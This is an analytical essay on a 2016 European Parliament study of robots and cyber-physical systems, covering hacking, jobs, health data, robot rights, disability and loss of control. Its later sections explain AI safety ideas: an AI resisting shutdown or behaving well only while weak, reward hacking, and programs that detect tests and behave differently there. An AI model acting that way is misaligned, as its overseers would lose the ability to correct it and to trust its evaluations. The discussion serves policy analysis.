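Van Woensel and McCormack saw benefits and dangers in almost every machine they discussed. A robot can enter a collapsed building and spare a rescue worker the risk. A drone can help border guards watch a coastline and can show aid workers where refugees need help, but the same kind of drone can carry explosives. In 2015 a man in Japan landed a drone carrying radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office, and the Tokyo police began catching rogue drones in nets.

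The study also mentioned the danger drones pose to aircraft, which has since become a regular problem. In September 2025, Copenhagen airport stopped all flights for almost four hours after staff saw drones nearby.

Van Woensel and McCormack suggested that the good and bad effects might "balance out", leaving the world about as safe as before. Whether they do would be very hard to test, and may not be the most useful question. The people who gain are often different from those who lose, and finding an earthquake victim with a robot doesn't make up for the harm to a diabetic whose insulin pump has been hacked.

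The study's explanation of why cyber-physical systems are easy to hack has held up well. Ordinary information technology stores and sends data, while "operational technology" opens valves, turns motors and switches power on and off. Owners often keep operational technology for decades and are reluctant to interrupt it for updates, so its security tends to be worse. Connecting the two lets an engineer control a wind farm from an office, but it also lets an intruder on the office network reach the turbines.

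Poland had a serious attack of this kind on 29 December 2025. According to CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, attackers got into more than 30 wind and solar sites and damaged the equipment that operators use to monitor and control them remotely. The sites kept producing electricity, but operators lost contact with them.

The warning about medical devices was also reasonable. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned patients that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic insulin pumps and change their settings, and the company recalled the pumps. The agency knew of no patients harmed that way.

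The proposed remedy has done less well. Van Woensel and McCormack put a good deal of hope in quantum cryptography, which they said would be impossible to defeat, "at least in theory". It usually means sending an encryption key as single particles of light, so that anyone who intercepts the key disturbs it and can be detected. This protects messages in transit, but not a pump that accepts commands from anyone within range or a wind farm whose operator never changed the factory password. Quantum cryptography also needs special equipment. Governments have mostly preferred new mathematical codes that run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum computers. The US standards agency published the first of these in 2024.

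Van Woensel and McCormack also worried about surveillance. They asked whether anyone would link records of people's purchases, habits and journeys, and whether people who felt watched all the time would behave differently. If so, the public might turn against the machines. They thought legislators might have to rework the concept of privacy and decide whether the individual, the organisation that collects the data or a political institution should keep it safe.

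Another question of responsibility was who gives a machine its values. What is ethical depends on the situation, so someone has to decide in advance what a robot should take into account. Van Woensel and McCormack asked whether governments should set an ethical code by law, but left the question open.

### Jobs

The staff's posts contain three different forecasts about work: machines would replace some workers, new jobs would make up for the losses, and the remaining jobs would change.

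The clearest example of replacement was Uber. Van Woensel and McCormack said it was already planning to replace 160,000 drivers with driverless cabs. In 2020 Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora, a trucking company that puts an observer in the driver's seat. In 2025 Uber had more than eight million drivers and couriers worldwide. It now offers rides in other companies' driverless cars in some cities, so replacement may still come, but the number of drivers rose sharply in the first ten years after the study.

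Van Woensel and McCormack expected that robots would take over low-skilled and semi-skilled farm work, and that "an equal number of new roles", such as agricultural robot engineers, would appear. They didn't explain why the numbers would match. Even if they do, a 55-year-old fruit picker who loses work to a robot is unlikely to be hired as an engineer.

They also wrote that farming's share of Dutch employment had fallen from 30% to 2.6% since 1990. The year is almost certainly a misprint for 1900, because by 1990 only about one Dutch worker in twenty was in farming. The fall is less alarming over a century, because families have time to adjust as children choose different work from their parents. Over 25 years, many of the farmers themselves would have had to find other work.

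In manufacturing, Van Woensel and Kelly expected digital skills to matter more and physical strength less, which could keep workers healthier and let them work later in life. Ten years is too short a time to check a forecast about people's health over several decades.

Some of the clearest signs of job losses by 2026 were in offices. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) found that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

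Economists disagree about AI's wider effect on jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment had fallen among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, compared with less exposed jobs. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found no sign that the mix of occupations in the US was changing unusually fast. Both could be right, since young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the labour market. On the evidence so far, AI has changed many jobs and eliminated comparatively few, but it is too early to say whether that will last.

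### The AI that moved fastest

In 2016 the experts expected progress in machines built for specific jobs, such as self-driving cars and insulin pumps. Many of those machines have improved, but the fastest progress came in general-purpose models, which companies train on huge amounts of text, code and images, and which people use for many different tasks.

By 2026 these models could write essays, answer medical questions and work through long tasks as agents, choosing and carrying out a series of steps on a computer by themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described using Anthropic's model Claude to translate a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

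The models still have obvious weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Still, it is remarkable that Epoch could try the same few programs on such varied work. None of the machines in the seven papers was meant to be that versatile.

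General-purpose models have also begun to affect the seven fields from outside, through uses such as the Microsoft diagnostic system and through security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) confirmed a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but was less sure about the practical gain in finding them. People who protect pumps and power grids now have to consider attackers who use such a model.

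Van Woensel and Kelly wrote that advances in cyber-physical systems could allow for intelligent machines that can learn. The influence has largely run the other way. Software companies developed learning systems first, mostly without any machinery, and robot makers then began to borrow them. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its general-purpose model Gemini adapted to control robot arms.

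## What did the four scenarios explore?

The four scenarios explored how people might live with the machines described in the technical papers. They covered health and disability; farming; manufacturing and security; and energy and security. Each followed fictional characters whose habits, hopes and fears brought out the tensions. A character can, for example, enjoy the free time a milking robot gives him but still miss his cows.

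Van Woensel and colleagues wrote that the stories were meant to guide a deeper analysis of possible concerns, and Technopolis Group describes the whole project as the development of scenarios. The full texts are in the study's second annex. The questions that the workshop drew from the stories show the concerns behind them, but not their plots.

The study's four scenarios covered seven technical fields. One scenario dealt with both healthcare and disability, and two had security in their titles. No scenario was devoted to transport, which is odd because the foresight unit's favourite example was a driverless car taking a child to school.

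### Health data and medical authority

One group of questions was about insurers' access to patient data. A machine that monitors a patient also records in detail how that patient lives, and insurers would like to see that information.

Letting people refuse to share their data may not be enough to protect their privacy, as the legal scholar Scott Peppet explains in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Suppose five customers will cost an insurer €100, €200, €300, €400 and €500 a year. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, €300. Then it offers a price based on personal data to anyone who shares it. The two cheapest customers accept because they will pay less. The average cost of the other three is now €400, so the €300 customer has a reason to share too. That leaves two customers with an average cost of €450, so the €400 customer also shares. The last customer can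 still refuse, but the insurer can infer from her refusal that she costs the most.

Real markets are more complicated, because people don't know their own risks exactly and some will pay for privacy. But insurers have moved in this direction. In 2018 the American life insurer John Hancock added a fitness programme to all its policies, with rewards for customers who, like the five in the example, chose to share their data, in this case from devices such as smartwatches.

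To prevent this, a legislator has to restrict what insurers may use to set prices, not just require consent. The EU already does this for sex. Since December 2012, after a ruling by its Court of Justice, insurers have had to offer men and women the same premiums. The drawback is that low-risk customers pay more than they otherwise would.

Participants in the workshop also discussed the authority of doctors relative to AI. Leaving the decision to the doctor works only if doctors know when to trust the software, and two experiments suggest that they often don't.

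Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored about 92%, yet many of the doctors who had it benefited little from it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found the opposite problem in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

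Legal worries could further discourage doctors from overruling the software. If a hospital can show that its software is usually right, a doctor who overrules it and makes a mistake will have to justify that decision, while one who follows it into a mistake can say that most colleagues would have done the same. Doctors might therefore gradually stop overruling the software, even though they would still have the legal authority to do so.

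### Robots that appear to feel

Some of the workshop's questions were about robots that appear to have feelings. A robot doesn't need feelings to affect how people treat it. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to do tasks with a small humanoid robot and then told them they could switch it off. For 43 of the volunteers, the robot followed a script in which it begged them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen left it on, and the others took longer to switch it off than volunteers whose robot had not objected.

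If the imaginary heart patient's care robot looks hurt when he refuses a tablet, he may take it to be kind. His family and doctor might be pleased, but he would be basing a medical decision on the feelings of a robot that probably has none.

There is also a case for letting robots seem responsive. Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked, with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some got the working robot, some got the same seal switched off, and some got only their usual care. People talked to and looked at the working seal more than the switched-off one. However, the benefits for mood and agitation were modest, and the switched-off seal provided some of them too. A robot may therefore not need to seem very responsive to comfort people.

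Participants in the workshop also discussed rights for robots, which people favour for different reasons. One is that a robot that could suffer would have a claim of its own, as an animal does. Another is that even a robot without feelings might deserve some protection for the sake of people, if kicking a machine that whimpers makes someone more likely to kick a dog. Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, has explored this second argument for companion robots. It depends on a psychological effect that nobody has established, and it would support something more like a ban on cruelty than a right to vote or own property. A robot wouldn't need feelings to be given electronic personality, a proposed legal status meant to help settle who pays for damage.

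In the deliberately unpleasantly titled *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) rejected robot rights on fairly practical grounds: people design and own robots, so they can and should avoid building any to which they would owe something. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, think that some possible machines would deserve the same moral consideration as people, but they reach a similar view about design. They argue that developers should avoid machines whose moral status is unclear, and that a machine should provoke emotional reactions that fit its actual status, so a robot that can't suffer shouldn't be designed to beg.

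In 2016 the question about appearances was more useful to legislators, because companies were already selling robots with faces and voices, and there was no good reason to think any of them felt anything. The question of moral status has since become more practical, mainly for software without a body. In August 2025 Anthropic let some versions of Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have welfare that matters, though the company said it was highly uncertain whether they do.

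### Goods that change after sale

Participants also asked about products whose software changes after purchase. In 2016 the EU's liability rules were better suited to products that stay the same after sale, such as toasters. Under the 1985 directive on defective products, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. Suppose a company sells a lifting robot in 2030, and a software update in 2033 makes the arm move faster. If the arm then breaks someone's wrist, the company could argue that the robot was safe when sold.

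Owners can also lose out when the updates stop. Jibo, a talking home robot that cost about $900, told its owners in 2019 that its servers would soon shut down. Nothing in the robot had worn out, but much of what people had paid for ran on those servers.

The workshop's question about who owns a design is hard to answer because several people may contribute to one in a factory that makes customised goods. For example, a factory might print a chair that a designer drew, a customer widened by ten centimetres, and a program reinforced so that it wouldn't collapse. EU copyright law protects an author's "own intellectual creation", which covers the designer's drawing if it is original enough. The customer's change would probably not qualify, and neither would the program's if no person made the creative choices.

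The owner of the chair's design collects royalties, but if the chair collapses and injures a guest, its designer may be held responsible. The people who made the chair may then all wish they had been less involved in the design. They can divide the money by contract, but the contract can't take away the guest's rights.

### Farms and power grids

The farming scenario was closest to a change that had already begun. Dutch farmers had been using milking robots since the 1990s, so there was already some evidence on Van Woensel and McCormack's question about farmers and their animals. In *Cows desiring to be milked?*, Driessen and Heutinck (2015) found that the robots had changed ideas about good farming as well as the daily routine.

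On a conventional farm, the farmer brings the cows in to be milked, usually twice a day. With a milking robot, each cow can go when she likes and avoid a crowd or a bossy neighbour, so people who favour the robots can say with some reason that they give cows freedom. But the robot also tempts her in with feed, and a farmer may get rid of a cow that won't use it or whose udder doesn't suit it. The farmer learns about the herd from figures on a screen, which can reveal an infection early, but may spend less time among the animals. Whether the cows are better off depends partly on how much someone values a cow's freedom.

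In energy, the needs of the network can conflict with those of the household. A smart grid can prevent a blackout by turning down thousands of heaters for half an hour. Most people wouldn't notice, but someone old and ill might. Such a grid also depends on meter readings, which had already caused a political fight in the Netherlands. *Smart Metering and Privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2013) describes how the Dutch Senate refused in 2009 to make smart meters compulsory, largely because detailed readings would intrude on life at home. The Netherlands then introduced the meters with a right to refuse them.

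### When the meaning of a word changes

Many of these questions stem from the study's claim that technology unsettles the meaning of concepts such as "human", "body", "disabled", "nature" and "security". This claim differs from the familiar point that technology changes what people value. If it is right, people in 2050 might agree that the law should protect disabled people but no longer agree on who is disabled.

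"Security" is a mild example. For a government, energy security used to mean having enough fuel and power. Once meters and switches are online, it also means keeping intruders out of the network. A household may feel less secure because of the data used to maintain its power supply.

"Body" is harder, as the case of the American company Second Sight shows. It sold an implant that gave some blind people limited artificial vision, and more than 350 people received one. IEEE Spectrum (2022), in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, reported that the company had abandoned the technology, leaving users without repairs or upgrades. This is unfortunate but ordinary if the implant is a product, since firms often drop old models, but if it is part of the user's body, the decision looks more like withdrawing medical treatment.

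The meaning of "disabled" would be hardest to settle if a large majority of people enhanced themselves. In a warehouse in 2050, for example, nine in ten workers might have an implant that improves their memory, and supervisors might be used to reading out forty instructions once, at the start of a shift. A worker named Ana, who has no implant and doesn't want one, would keep making mistakes, even though her memory would have been ordinary in 2016. This raises the question of whether she is disabled.

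Ana isn't impaired by a fixed medical standard, because nothing is wrong with her brain. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed a standard that depends on other people, in which a function is unhealthy if it falls below what is typical for the species at that age and sex. Boorse had natural functions in mind, measured over a long period. But if implants eventually counted as typical, Ana would become impaired even though nothing about her had changed.

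The United Nations convention on disability, which the EU has joined, instead describes disability as the result of long-term impairments interacting with barriers in society. Ana faces a barrier, since the supervisor could write the instructions down. But the convention also refers to an impairment, and it is unclear whether she has one.

Ana's job may depend on whether she counts as disabled. Since 2000, EU law has required employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, unless the cost would be disproportionate. If Ana qualifies, she can probably insist on written instructions. If she doesn't, her employer may be free to tell her to get the implant or find other work. But to get the protection, she would have to accept that an ordinary human memory is a defect. Her employer might even offer to pay for the implant as its adjustment.

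Courts have already dealt with a simpler version of this. In 1999 the US Supreme Court ruled against twin sisters whom United Airlines had turned down as pilots because of poor eyesight. It said they weren't disabled, because they could see normally with glasses. Congress changed the law in 2008 so that courts would generally ignore the help a person gets from a device or medicine, but it made an exception for ordinary glasses and contact lenses. Glasses are so common that lawmakers treat people who wear them differently from people who use hearing aids.

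Enhancement may also give a disabled person an unfair advantage. Markus Rehm, a German long jumper with a carbon-fibre blade in place of his lower right leg, won his country's national championship in 2014 against athletes with two natural legs. He wasn't allowed to compete at the 2016 Olympics because he couldn't prove that the blade gave him no overall advantage.

These cases support the study's claim, but technology is not the only thing that changes concepts. In 1976 a British group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, argued that society disables people by excluding them. That idea came from a political campaign and has probably done more to change the meaning of "disabled" than any implant. Legislators also have some control over the words they use. They could decide now that nobody should lose legal protection for declining an enhancement, whether or not anyone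 calls that person disabled.

### What the four futures share

All four scenarios assume that the technology has matured and spread. This is a sensible way to look for soft impacts, many of which appear only when a machine works well. For example, people may come to depend on a care robot if it is reliable. But the assumption leaves out the earlier years, when machines are unreliable and only some people can afford them. Ten years after the study, Europe is still at that stage with driverless cars and care robots.

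The workshop's main questions don't depend on a disaster. Those about insurers, doctors, robot feelings and design rights would arise even if every machine did exactly what its maker intended. The question about software updates comes closest to involving a failure, and even there the likely result is an injury and a lawsuit. The scenarios may still include an accident or a break-in, since people could read about a blackout and still want to talk about data.

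The project's security briefing covered hackers, as Van Woensel and McCormack reported, and an attacker would have fitted easily into either of the scenarios with "security" in the title. But in the workshop's questions, the opposing interests mostly belong to businesses. A machine may work against its user, for example by passing data to an insurer, because a company has set it up that way. None of the main themes concerns a machine that pursues a goal nobody gave it, or one that resists being switched off without being scripted to.

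## How near did the study come to highly autonomous AI, loss of control and long-term risk?

The study came fairly close to the topic of loss of control, mostly in slow, undramatic forms. It barely touched on highly autonomous AI, and its main report has nothing on long-term risk. The relevant passages are short and scattered. They start with machines that act alone in a single task, and each later passage goes a little further.

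### Machines that act alone in one task

Almost every robot in the study acts alone at some point, as a driverless car does when it brakes, but this is autonomy only in JURI's limited sense.

Control is already a problem at this level. In their podcast text, Van Woensel and McCormack wrote that people have to be able to predict a system's behaviour to keep control of it, and that the ability to control such systems "needs to be studied". Predictability is a sensible requirement for someone who works beside a robot arm, because she can stay out of its way if she knows where it is about to move.

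Predicting what a machine will do is a less useful way to control it once it is better than people at its task. In its second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Its developers could not have foreseen the move, because anyone who could predict all of AlphaGo's moves could play as well as AlphaGo. They could predict only that it would probably win. Control over a very capable system therefore has to depend on other things, such as limits on what it can do and a reliable way to stop it.

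Van Woensel and McCormack instead asked who should give a robot its values. This treats control as a matter of giving a machine good instructions in advance. It doesn't cover what people should do if a machine that is already running turns out to have bad instructions.

### Products that learn the wrong thing

The study went further when it discussed products whose algorithms keep learning after sale. The researchers worried that such products might "evolve in an undesirable way". Unlike a manufacturer's software update, this is a change nobody has decided to make.

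Suppose the heart patient's care robot adjusts its reminders so that he takes as many of his tablets as possible. It tries different times and finds that he refuses one tablet in five at six o'clock but only one in twenty at ten, when he is tired and wants to go to bed, so it moves the reminders to ten. Later it finds that mentioning his daughter works better still. After a year the robot has an effective routine for wearing him down, although no engineer designed it and no single adjustment looked alarming. Tests before sale would not have found the routine, because it developed in his home.

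Something similar had just happened with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and that learned partly from the messages people sent it on Twitter. Some users taught it racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. A company would find it much harder to withdraw thousands of care robots that patients depended on.

Delvaux (2016) approached the same problem through liability in her draft of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. She wrote that robots that learn from their own experience would be somewhat unpredictable, and that existing law would not fully cover the damage they caused. A better liability rule would help the patient get compensation and give the manufacturer a reason to be careful, but someone would still have to notice the routine and correct it. The study's concern about how products evolve is therefore closer to loss of control than the question of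 who pays is, although anyone could still unplug this robot.

The researchers also said that cyber-physical systems might be used to defeat official tests. They meant fraud by people, although a reader today might take this as a warning about AI that behaves well only during an evaluation. Volkswagen had recently committed such fraud. In September 2015 US regulators announced that software in its diesel cars detected when a car was being tested for emissions, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

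Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a program can also come to defeat a test without anyone intending it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying, mutating programs from getting faster. After each mutation, his system measured the program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any program that had sped up. The population got faster anyway, because the surviving programs had evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying there. A law against fraud doesn't help in a case like this, because nobody has committed fraud.

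### People who stop paying attention

The study also raised the concern that people would disengage as hidden systems took control away from them, which could happen even if the machines worked perfectly well.

Research on pilots shows one way this can happen. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. People who supervise a machine may therefore be able to work its controls but not understand the situation well enough to take over safely.

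Pilots know that they have an autopilot, but the systems that worried the researchers were hidden, so people might not know that there was anything to take over. Suppose a grid operator's software turns down an elderly woman's heating on winter evenings. She assumes the boiler is getting old and puts on another jumper, so she never uses her right to override the software. Because she doesn't complain, the operator records her as a satisfied customer, and the software keeps turning down her heating.

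This concern holds up better today than most of the study. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence without any sudden takeover by AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of that work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people will find it harder to change what those institutions do. Both works describe people gradually losing control because they stop using it, but the 2016 study focused on daily life and didn't follow the process as far.

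One could reasonably object to calling this loss of control. Most people can't repair their boiler, and that does them little harm because a technician can. Disengagement by ordinary users becomes dangerous when specialists disengage too, or when the systems become too complicated even for specialists to follow. The study dealt mostly with disengagement by users.

### Adoption that nobody can afford to refuse

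The researchers also saw that competition could push people into using machines they would rather do without. A technology can be "smart for one" but "dumb for all", a phrase the economist Robert Frank had used in *Luxury Fever* (1999) for choices that benefit a person only as long as others don't copy them.

The study's example was military robots. Suppose two hostile countries each have to decide whether a person must approve every shot. A robot that fires alone reacts faster, so it has an advantage over one that waits for approval. But if both countries let their robots fire alone, neither has the advantage and a false alarm could start a battle before anyone can stop it. The numbers below show how good each result is for each country, with 4 as the best:

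| | Country B requires approval | Country B lets robots fire alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A requires approval** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Country A lets robots fire alone** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B requires approval, A gets 4 rather than 3 by letting its robots fire without it. If B lets its robots fire without approval, A gets 2 rather than 1 by doing the same. The same reasoning applies to B, so both countries end up with 2, although they could each have had 3.

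This is a control problem even if every robot has a working off switch, because neither country dares to switch off its robots alone. A milder version occurred in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices fell sharply within minutes before mostly recovering. Regulators responded by extending the rules that pause trading for everyone at once, but no authority can pause two armies in the same way.

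The countries could make an agreement instead, and diplomats were discussing one when the study was nearly finished. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that April, argues that human control requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the chance to intervene in time, and someone who can be held accountable. The countries would also have to check on each other, which is difficult. An inspector can count missiles, but a robot that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't only by a software setting.

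Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already applied this kind of reasoning to the development of AI. *Racing to the Precipice* models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Having more teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. Better information about the other teams' progress can too, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skip precautions. The Parliament's study identified the same trap in the use of robots but didn't cover how competition might affect the people developing AI.

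Military robots were also an odd example for a study written for JURI, whose own report left out weapons. On this point the study went beyond what the committee strictly needed.

### Robots without constraints

The study also raised the possibility of robots acting without ethical or operational constraints. Van Woensel and McCormack asked whether people are safe near machines with "no moral or ethical codes", and gave the example of a military robot that mistakes civilians for opponents.

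A weapon can stay within its operational limits and still violate ethical ones. In a brief published by the think tank CNAS in April 2016, Scharre and Sayler described future weapons that a person would program and launch, but that would select their own targets over a wide area within preset limits. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, already did something similar. It circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives at the source. If the enemy puts a radar on the roof of a hospital, the Harpy can hit the hospital while staying within its operational limits.

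A robot can lack constraints without being intelligent, so it isn't necessarily highly autonomous AI. For example, a lawnmower that drives through a hedge and into the road has no effective constraints. If nobody can call back a weapon after launch, its operators have literally lost control of it, but only until it runs out of fuel, and it can't do anything except attack.

The requirement that people can intervene in time is more useful than a general demand for constraints, because it applies even when someone has set the wrong constraints. It is also relevant to both weapons and more advanced AI. Roff and Moyes wrote their paper with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that also funded research on the long-term safety of AI. Some people were therefore already working on both subjects at the time of the study.

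### "Super smart, quick, strong cyborgs"

The closest the study comes to discussing machines that outdo people and escape their control is the phrase "Control of super smart, quick, strong cyborgs". It appears without analysis in a list of concerns that law cannot address, and its meaning isn't obvious.

A cyborg is usually a person with technology built into the body. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the word in 1960, in an article about adapting astronauts to live in space. In this sense, the concern would be about enhanced people, such as a criminal with an implant and a powered suit whom the police can't restrain. Parliament had seen the word used this way before. STOA published a study of human enhancement in 2009, and Hartley, in *EU advises on posthuman cyborg future*, wondered whether people had been cyborgs since they invented the wheel and cart. Delvaux's draft also has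 a paragraph on enhancement, and proposed ethics committees in hospitals to deal with difficult cases.

But "cyborg" could also be a loose word for an advanced robot. "Super smart, quick, strong" sounds more like a robot in a film than a patient with an implant. If the researchers meant this, they named the possibility of losing control of highly capable machines but didn't pursue it.

"Control of" is ambiguous too, because it could refer to who gets to control the cyborgs rather than whether anyone can. If an employer pays for a worker's memory implant, it might also want to manage the implant's software. A dispute over that would be about power between people, and employment law could deal with at least part of it.

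The phrase more likely refers to enhanced people, though it is too short to be certain. It appears in a list of effects that Henshaw and van Barneveld thought hard to turn into legislation. These were essentially soft impacts, and enhancement fits that description well. A machine that is stronger and cleverer than people and that nobody can stop fits it much less well, because few people would call that harmless or a private matter, though they might well doubt that it will ever happen.

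The discussion probably stopped there because the project's last stage was a search for existing laws to review, and there was no law on superhuman machines. But it was too pessimistic to treat the subject as one that law couldn't address, because legislators sometimes regulate things that don't exist yet. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, although nobody is known to have cloned one. Similarly, a law could require developers to get a licence, or to show that they can shut a system down, even if nobody knows when a superhuman machine might arrive.

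### Lasting harm to humanity

The main report doesn't discuss AI doing lasting harm to humanity as a whole. Neither do the staff's announcement, the published summary of the policy briefing, the podcast, or the posts on farming, manufacturing, transport and security. If the subject comes up in the annexes, which hold the longer technical papers and the scenarios, the editors didn't carry it over into the main report.

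The gap exists even though the European Parliamentary Research Service wanted the briefing to help MEPs plan ahead rather than react to "some unforeseen event, accident or disaster". The disasters Parliament's staff described were local, such as a fatal dose from a hacked medical device. Weighing benefits against harms, as Van Woensel and McCormack did, works reasonably well for car crashes, which are frequent and limited. But a small chance of permanent harm to everyone won't affect the result unless someone thinks to include it.

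The study looked far enough ahead for the question of highly autonomous AI to arise. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers and others interested in the field for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity at about one in three.

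These figures call for some caution because only about a third of the people invited took part, and some of them were at conferences on human-level AI, which are likely to attract people who expect it. In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, got more sceptical answers about superintelligence from 80 fellows of the main American AI association. About two-thirds thought it was more than 25 years away, and a quarter thought it would never arrive.

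An MEP in 2016 could therefore have reasonably concluded that superhuman AI was unlikely before 2050. But STOA's scenarios were meant to explore possible futures whether or not they were likely, so low likelihood is a weak reason for leaving superhuman AI out.

### What AI safety researchers had already written

The best-known work on long-term risk at the time was *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that machines far more capable than people in almost every field would not have good goals just because they were intelligent. He also argued that some steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, would be useful for achieving very different goals.

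For example, a highly autonomous system told to cut a dairy farm's costs can't do so while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent the farmer from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike farmers. Bostrom also warned that such a system might cooperate while it was weak, because resisting too early would fail. A long record of good behaviour would then be poor evidence that it was safe.

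Critics thought this was too speculative. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bostrom's argument also depends on a system that pursues its goal consistently and becomes powerful before people can correct it, and nobody had built anything like that by 2016. Bostrom considered brain implants as a route to superintelligence, but he thought they were unlikely to be widely used for enhancement any time soon, and he saw ordinary computers as the greater danger.

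*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, is a fairer comparison because it deals with machines much like the ones in the study. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published it on 21 June, three weeks after the date on Technopolis's listing, so the study couldn't have drawn on it. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and pointed out that a system with direct control over physical equipment can do harm that people can't necessarily correct or oversee.

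Their running example was a robot that cleans an office. All five of the problems they described could also affect machines in the study:

| Problem | The cleaning robot | A machine from the study |
|---|---|---|
| **Side effects:** the goal leaves out something people care about | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | A smart grid reduces peak demand by letting a sick man's flat get cold |
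| **Reward hacking:** the machine gets a good score without doing the job | It covers up a mess so that its camera can't detect it | A care robot learns to ask about tablets in a way that gets a "yes" even if the patient hasn't taken them |
| **Limited oversight:** people can't check every decision | It has to treat a lost phone differently from a sweet wrapper without asking each time | A diagnostic system reads thousands of scans and doctors check only a few |
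| **Unsafe exploration:** the machine learns from dangerous experiments | It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | A farm robot tries a new dose of pesticide on a whole field |
| **Unfamiliar conditions:** the machine's training doesn't fit its surroundings | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor | A driverless car trained on dry roads meets snow |

Reward hacking is the least intuitive of these, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose an office has ten messes, each takes six minutes to clean, and the robot loses one point a minute for every mess it can see. The robot loses 330 points if it cleans them all (ten a minute for the first six minutes, nine a minute for the next six, and so on), but none if it immediately turns its camera to the wall.

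The manager might then switch to giving the robot ten points for each mess it cleans up. The robot can now earn 100 points by cleaning the office, and more by emptying the bin onto the floor and cleaning that up too. Both scoring systems sound reasonable but reward something other than a clean office. One of the paper's suggestions was to leave a few loopholes open on purpose and raise an alarm if the machine uses one.

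Off switches can cause a similar problem, as Orseau and Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a warehouse robot can earn two points an hour by sorting boxes indoors or three by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, the staff switch it off and carry it inside. Fetching then earns an average of only 1.5 points an hour. The staff meant only to protect the robot, but switching it off also teaches it to stay indoors, although they would rather it went out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods avoid this problem and that others can be modified to avoid it.

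The study's phrase about products that "evolve in an undesirable way" could cover many of these failures, but it doesn't explain their causes. The causes matter to a legislator because different causes call for different rules. A safety inspector looking for reward hacking would want to know what the manufacturer had trained the product to maximise, while one trying to prevent accidents in unfamiliar conditions would need to know where the manufacturer had tested it.

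### How much JURI's question excuses

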